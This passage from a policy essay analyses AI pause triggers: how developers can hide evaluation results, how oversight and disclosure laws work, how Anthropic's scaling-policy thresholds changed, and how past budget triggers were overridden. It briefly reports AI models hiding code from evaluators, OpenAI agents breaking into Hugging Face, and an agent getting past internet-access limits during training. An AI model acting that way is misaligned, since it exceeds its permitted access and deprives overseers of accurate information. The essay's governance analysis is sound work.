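- the panel knows which way the developer wants to move it, and draws the right conclusion from silence.

Honest ignorance breaks the first condition. Let q be the chance that a developer has a test result, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers publish any score below some level c and hide the rest. At that level, a developer gains nothing by publishing, so c must also be the panel's estimate for a silent developer. Working out that estimate gives

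qc² − 2c + 1 = 0, so c = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q.

If half of developers have a result, the panel estimates a silent developer's score at 0.59, and developers hide any worse score. The estimate rises to 0.76 if 90 percent have a result, but only to 0.91 if 99 percent do. Developers can therefore hide the worst 9 percent of results even when only 1 percent of developers have no result. A regulator who wants silence to be informative therefore has to require the tests, not just ask for existing results.

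Trade secrets break the third condition. Suppose every developer has a result, but publishing it gives away secrets worth as much to the developer as 10 points on the panel's estimate. Developers with scores above 80 then stay silent, and the panel assumes a score of 90 for all of them. A developer at 81 accepts an estimate that is 9 points too high because correcting it would mean giving away secrets worth 10 points.

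The last condition can also fail. A company selling shares may want to publish a high score to look capable, even though it may have reasons to hide it.

### Making missing data count

Most forecasters won't do this reasoning consistently, so a trigger's designers could build it into the rule. For an evidence trigger, an overdue test would count as a reading above the threshold. For a forecast trigger, the organizers could add a fixed number of points to the pooled forecast for each required result that doesn't arrive. In the panel of ten, where hiding a test lowered the mean from 22 to 19, adding three points would bring it back to 22 and start the pause.

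If a hidden test would have raised the forecast by eight points and the penalty for hiding it is only three points, the developer still gains by hiding it. The penalty should therefore equal the increase that the test's worst plausible result would have caused.

A charge that large would be hard on developers whose results are late for innocent reasons. Suppose a developer must submit ten test results a year, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being late because equipment broke or a contractor fell behind. The chance of at least one late result in a year is about 40 percent, and a pause is a severe penalty for an equipment failure. A regulator could allow a short grace period, offer to run the test herself, or have the first missing result trigger only extra monitoring.

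The rule also works only for data that someone knew to ask for. If an engineer notices something alarming while working on another problem and her observation goes unreported, no list of requested data will show that it's missing.

The trade secrets objection is stronger when the rule requires publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the company's redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He has a point, since publishing the details might increase the risk that a trigger is meant to reduce. The same is true of details that could help someone make a weapon or steal a model.

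But a regulator need not count data as missing if the developer has delivered them to her or to an approved reviewer, even if the public never sees them. This answers most of the objection, though every extra recipient might leak the data, and an office that held every laboratory's secrets would attract spies.

### Who can see inside, and who can stop them

| Remedy | Who sees what | Who can block it | Status in December 2026 |
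|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck's evaluators | AI evaluators see code, training runs and notes; the public sees probabilities | A laboratory or model that hides files | Proposal |
| External review of Anthropic's risk reports | Reviewers see a nearly complete report; the public sees their comments | Anthropic, in most cases | In use, voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside organizations see internal systems and data | The host company | Voluntary; under way at Anthropic |
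| Whistleblowing | Officials see what an employee shows them | An employer whose staff fear for their jobs | Legal protection in California and the EU |
| Reporting laws | Agencies see incident reports and risk assessments | Developers, through permitted redactions | In force in California and the EU; New York from January |

Abaluck's proposal would reveal the most, because his evaluators wouldn't rely on the company to choose what is relevant. He also wants regular audits of whether the information is complete. An auditor could compare the computing power that a laboratory paid for with the training runs it reported. He proposes punishing willful concealment with large civil penalties, loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models, and prosecution. If a developer saves $1 billion by hiding a test and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $10 billion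 to deter it. Losing permission to train may be a more realistic threat.

He is less confident about models that hide code from the evaluators on their own initiative. He thinks nobody can entirely prevent this and that evaluators should allow for it in their forecasts.

Outside reviewers can already get more information from developers by criticizing what they receive. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and to how Anthropic presented the evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided a supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for acceleration. METR could then judge the argument better, but the public still couldn't see the supplement.

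Under the policy, external reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but they must say whether they agree with the reasons for the redactions and whether any redactions bear on their disagreements with the report. Williams and Freund welcome the risk reports but object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A full review is required only in narrow circumstances.

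In September, Anthropic went further and promised to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access. McCandlish says that METR's autumn study began earlier and is separate from this plan. An evaluator who works inside the company is more likely to notice an engineer's stray observation than a reviewer who receives a finished report. But these are pledges, and a company that dislikes the evaluators' findings can limit their access or end the arrangement.

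Employees can see the information without an invitation, because Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a serious omission to an official, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would do so. If only five people knew, it would be 5 percent. The real figure for 200 is probably lower, because colleagues influence each other and may come under pressure over their judgements, but wide circulation still makes a secret harder to keep. Anthropic also promises anonymous channels for reporting breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

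### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This last duty matters most for a trigger because it covers models that the public hasn't seen. But the summaries are confidential, so a panel of outside forecasters would not normally see them.

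Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Employees with other duties may have to rely on more general laws. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a pause could cost.

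New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Since 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower law has protected employees who tell a government agency about something they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law applies to every kind of employer, and employees don't need to work on safety to be protected.

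The European Union has the strongest powers to demand evidence. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. A developer that refuses, or supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, which is significant even compared with the cost of a pause. EU whistleblower protection has also covered breaches of these rules since August 2026. But the duties mainly concern models that developers put on the European market, so the Commission may have no power over a model that a company uses only internally in California.

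## Whether a trigger holds once it fires

Even if the forecasters are honest and the evidence is complete, a trigger can fail if the people who promised to act on it change their minds. Once the forecast passes the threshold, a developer can lobby for an override or a change in the rule. Advocates of a pause can do the same when it is due to end.

### Promises that become costly to keep

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even well-meaning governments break promises that were sensible when they made them. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for levees. But once people have built houses there, levees cost less than letting the houses flood, so the government builds them. People expect this, so they build the houses despite the promise. A law against building there would have made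 the levees unnecessary.

The same thing can happen with a pause. In an earlier example, a $100 million safeguard was worth $200 million to a developer because it lowered the chance of a $1 billion pause by 20 percentage points. If the developer expects the regulator to cancel 60 percent of pauses, the safeguard is worth only $80 million, so the developer doesn't build it. If the trigger then fires, the pause has to last until somebody builds the safeguard. A longer pause costs more, which gives the regulator more reason to cancel it, as the developer expected.

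### Karnofsky's case for discretion

Karnofsky promoted if-then commitments in 2024 but later argued against making them rigid. He works at Anthropic and, as Williams and Freund note, led development of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause. He defended the change in an essay published the same day.

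His first objection is that a rigid commitment can force a company to do the wrong thing. It makes bad decisions harder if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, but good decisions harder if they didn't. For example, he says Anthropic's old policy led the company to concentrate its security work on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks some of this work was worthwhile, but worries that the company neglected more ordinary security.

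Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and the policy implied that the company would then need much stronger security to protect its models against government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down by about as much. He expected rivals to treat a pause by Anthropic alone as an opportunity. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't yet prove it was high, so he thought a pause might look like a false alarm.

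His second objection, which Anthropic shared, is that burdensome consequences distort the assessment. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wished it weren't under that pressure.

Outsiders can't check that reassurance, and Karnofsky has a stake in it. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. These events are consistent with the pressure Karnofsky describes, but they don't show that the 10 February decision was wrong. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage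 by the model, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had acted on uncertain evidence when doing so was less burdensome. In May 2025 it could no longer make a strong argument that its models posed little biological risk, so it introduced stricter safeguards (ASL-3) without proof that the risk was high. Anthropic says the burden was reasonable. Nine months later it still had no clear answer on how high the risk was, partly because laboratory studies take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the time the studies finish.

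### What critics replied

Williams and Freund worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The old promise made it embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They don't expect people to react as strongly to a report that admits the risk is high but defends deployment anyway. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they concluded that it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow.

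They also report complaints that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was. They argue that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be working harder for laws that would stop everyone. One reader of Karnofsky's essay had expected the commitment to be broken and was more upset by what he saw as an evasion of responsibility for regulation.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safety practices if it competes successfully. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, and that by competing it also encourages rivals to race toward more powerful AI.

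Karnofsky's second objection also has an answer he doesn't emphasize, which is to have an outside body judge the models. The pressure arose because the company that judged its models would also have borne the losses from a pause. With an outside body deciding, Anthropic's own assessors would have mattered less, though the company would have had a reason to lobby that body. His concern about rivals also applies less to a law that covers every developer. His point that people predict the future badly applies to laws too, and laws are usually harder to correct.

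### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment always allowed exceptions, although Semafor calls it a binary trigger. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

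Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used this exit when the time came. Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy openly and early, because he thought using the exit would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment without alarming anyone as soon as it became inconvenient. He had begun pushing for the revision a year earlier, so the old policy was at least slow to change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the existing ASL-3 protections but turned the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The company now sets public goals for its own future work and grades itself on them. These goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards almost three months early. But Anthropic itself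 compared the system with its outside testers, and it would have had no duty to pause if it had missed the goal.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. They concern models that have crossed its threshold for AI-driven research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
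- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

It also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

These promises may seldom apply. Leading developers are often only months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare. The second situation requires every relevant competitor to be careful. If there are five, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its care, the chance that all five do is only about 33 percent. Anthropic also judges its competitors itself, and it gains commercially if it decides it needn't wait.

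Anthropic requires its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve its risk reports. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk and defends going ahead largely by arguing that its own models add little to that risk.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has rewritten the research threshold several times:

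| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Separate thresholds for automating an entry-level researcher's work and for dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress that Anthropic "observes or expects" to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI |
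| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and further acceleration must seem likely, not just possible |

Anthropic added the words "observe or expect", which make the threshold partly a forecast trigger, in April. The company makes the forecast itself.

The July changes made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic explained that a steady or slowing pace of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a shortage of chips cut progress from 10 points a year to 4, and AI tools brought it back to 10. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as it would be without those tools, but the threshold for faster progress wouldn't be met. This distinction is reasonable because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but the company has a stake in whether the threshold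 is met, and it made the distinction while its models were getting close to it.

### Pausing without a rule

Version 3.1 also made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It did so in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also stopped general releases of new advanced models and adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA* adds that Anthropic will extend the training delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

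No rule required these steps, and Anthropic took them within two weeks of its stock market debut, when investors could punish a delay. This is good evidence that a company can restrain itself without a trigger. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong." Anthropic's restraint has so far been mostly voluntary, and nobody outside the company can require an extension in January.

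OpenAI has paused voluntarily, and it has also given itself a written exit from its safety requirements. In April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under these conditions, competition alone doesn't justify an adjustment. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a developer that wants to lower its safeguards has a reason to describe its rival's as weak.

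The pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

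OpenAI could respond quickly to problems that a trigger's designers might not have thought of. But it acted only after the incidents, and it decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

### The American deficit targets

The United States has tied budget decisions to official forecasts several times. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, automatic spending cuts would follow, half of them in defense. Social Security and some other programs were exempt.

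At first, the budget offices of Congress and the president each made a forecast. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed the forecasts and told the president how much to cut. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't give him this power, because it was a power to carry out the law and Congress could remove him from office. Congress then voted to confirm the first year's cuts, which were between 4 and 5 percent of the affected spending.

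In 1987, Congress gave the deciding forecast to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. It also raised the targets and postponed a balanced budget until 1993. The table gives the results in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Original target | Revised target | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
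| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The cuts depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year. An optimistic forecast could prevent them, and nothing happened if the deficit later turned out larger. The president's office usually forecast smaller deficits than Congress's did. Lawmakers also shifted a military payday from one fiscal year to another to make the deficit look smaller. A recession and the rescue of failed savings banks also increased the deficit in 1990 and 1991, so optimism did not cause all of the gap in those years.

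By 1990 the law would have required cuts of about a third in many programs. Congress and the president replaced it with limits on spending and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. The small cuts of 1986 had survived even a defeat in court, but nobody was willing to carry out the large ones. Anthropic similarly introduced manageable safeguards and then dropped a commitment that might have meant pausing for years. Optimistic forecasts make this problem worse by postponing action while the danger grows, so the action required is larger and harder to accept when the trigger fires.

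### Two Medicare triggers

A 2003 law created a much weaker trigger for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Each year, Medicare's trustees, most of whom are senior members of the administration, forecast whether general tax revenue will have to cover more than 45 percent of the program's costs within seven years. If the answer is yes two years in a row, they issue a funding warning. The president is then supposed to propose a remedy, which Congress must consider under a faster procedure.

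The Medicare trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President Bush sent Congress a proposal in 2008, but the House of Representatives voted to suspend the faster procedure for considering it, and the next House suspended the procedure again. The trustees issued more warnings, but Congress didn't pass a law in response. A simple majority in one chamber could cancel the forecast's main consequence, so nobody needed to distort the forecast.

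The health reform of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which was supposed to be harder to ignore. If Medicare's chief actuary forecast that spending per patient would grow faster than a set rate, the board would have to propose savings. The proposals would take effect automatically unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere, and the Senate would need a three-fifths majority to waive that requirement.

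The trigger for Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board never fired, because spending grew slowly. No president nominated any members to the board, but if the trigger had fired, the health secretary would have had to propose the savings instead. In 2017, Medicare's trustees expected the trigger to fire in 2021. Congress abolished the board in February 2018, with support from both parties, doctors' groups and drug companies.

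The 2010 law tried to make abolition difficult by requiring three-fifths of each chamber under a special procedure. Congress ignored this procedure and used an ordinary budget bill, which passed the House by 240 votes to 186, less than three-fifths. Opponents of the trigger knew roughly when it would fire and repealed it before then, so they didn't have to influence the actuary or win an override.

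### What an override should cost

Officials need to be able to cancel a mistaken pause, but not so easily that developers can always get one cancelled. In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann studied a similar problem in monetary policy. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, and it incurs a penalty if it overrides the banker. The best penalty is somewhere in the middle, because nobody would believe the promise of low inflation if there were no penalty, and the banker would do too little in a severe crisis if overrides were impossible.

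In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the central banker. In ordinary times, it would lose more from an override than it would gain. In a crisis, the banker gives way just enough that an override isn't worthwhile. An agency that runs an AI trigger might also give way, by shortening a pause before anyone asks it to. If so, a record with no overrides wouldn't show that the agency had resisted pressure.

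A simplified version shows how high the cost should be. Let X be the amount the public would gain if the official ended the pause, L the extra weight she gives to developers' wishes, and c the cost to her of an override. She ends the pause when

X + L > c.

She ought to end it whenever X is above zero, so the best cost is c = L.

Suppose developers' lobbying sways the person who can override a pause as much as $5 billion of public benefit would. If an override costs her nothing, she cancels pauses worth up to $5 billion to the public. If it costs her the equivalent of $20 billion, she keeps pauses that do up to $15 billion more harm than good.

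If advocates have more influence than developers, L is negative. If L is minus $5 billion, she keeps pauses that do up to $5 billion of net harm even when overrides are free, and charging for overrides leads her to keep even more harmful ones. The charge should then apply to continuing the pause instead. Designers therefore have to predict which side will have more influence when the trigger fires, and they may well be wrong.

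An override also has to have consequences for the official who grants it. A $100 million fee for developers wouldn't deter one that would lose $1 billion from a pause, and the official would lose nothing by granting the override. She might be more careful if she had to sign it personally and defend it at a public hearing, at least while people were paying attention.

### Who decides, and by what majority

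Designers can give the decision to a body that didn't choose the threshold and doesn't benefit from AI growth. This makes it harder for a developer to win an override through a friendly ministry, but the new body will have its own biases. The public may blame a safety regulator for a disaster but not for a medicine that arrived late, so advocates will find it easier to persuade the regulator to prolong a pause than to end it. An economics ministry has the opposite bias. The Court based its decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* on who could remove the official, and designers of an AI trigger should also ask who can remove the official who controls it.

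They can also require a supermajority. Suppose a nine-member board votes on whether to cancel a pause. Each member independently votes to cancel 30 percent of the time if the pause is justified, and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. In some rows of the table, one side has already secured two votes.

| Mistake | Five votes needed to cancel | Six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a justified pause | 10% | 3% |
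| The same, with two votes secured by developers | 35% | 13% |
| Keeps an unjustified pause | 2% | 9% |
| The same, with two votes secured by advocates | 15% | 42% |

Requiring a sixth vote greatly reduces the developers' power, but it lets advocates with two votes keep an unjustified pause going 42 percent of the time. Designers could limit this by requiring a supermajority to cancel a pause in its first three months and a new vote to continue it after that.

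### Reasons and expiry dates

A commitment could require an official who overrides a trigger to publish her reasons, including her own estimate of the risk. This wouldn't stop a determined official, but it would let others check her judgment. If she cancels a pause, everyone can see what happens without one, so the organizers can score both her forecast and the panel's. They would have had to void the question if the pause had gone ahead.

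Suppose officials override ten separate warnings about minor incidents. The panel puts each risk at 24 percent, and the officials put it at 5 percent. The chance that none of the incidents happens is 6 percent if the panel is right and 60 percent if the officials are right, so the results of ten overrides could show whose estimates to trust. A single override of a warning about a worldwide disaster could show this only if the disaster happened.

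Officials should also have to publish their reasons for continuing a pause. Otherwise only those who want to end it have to make an argument that others can criticize. Developers and advocates would both offer to write the reasons, so a useful statement would include new evidence, a probability and a date for checking it.

An override can also expire. If it lasts three months, the pause resumes unless the official renews the override, so developers have to persuade the official each time. If they have a 70 percent chance each time, they have only a 24 percent chance of avoiding the pause for a year. But repeated stops and starts would be expensive, and three months may be long enough to do lasting harm. Although a regulator can stop a training run again, she can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so temporary overrides should not cover releases of that kind.

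A pause can expire too, in which case advocates have to win every renewal. Developers would have a reason to delay the renewal vote or withhold the evidence required for it. The designers could write the pause so that it extends automatically if a developer hasn't delivered the required tests, and ends if the regulator misses her deadline.

### Changing the rule itself

Congress's repeal of the Medicare board shows that making a rule hard to override offers little protection if the rule itself is easier to change. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though it described some of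 the changes as minor.

If weaker thresholds took effect only after six months' notice, a developer couldn't raise a threshold just before its model crossed it. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once, but advocates could then use a brief scare to get one adopted, and it would bind everyone for at least six months. To limit this risk, designers could make emergency thresholds lapse after two months unless the rule-making body confirmed them.

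A company can impose a notice period on itself, but it can also remove it. A contract with an outside organization, or a license condition that only a regulator can change, would be harder to escape. A law would be harder still, but a later legislature could always repeal it.
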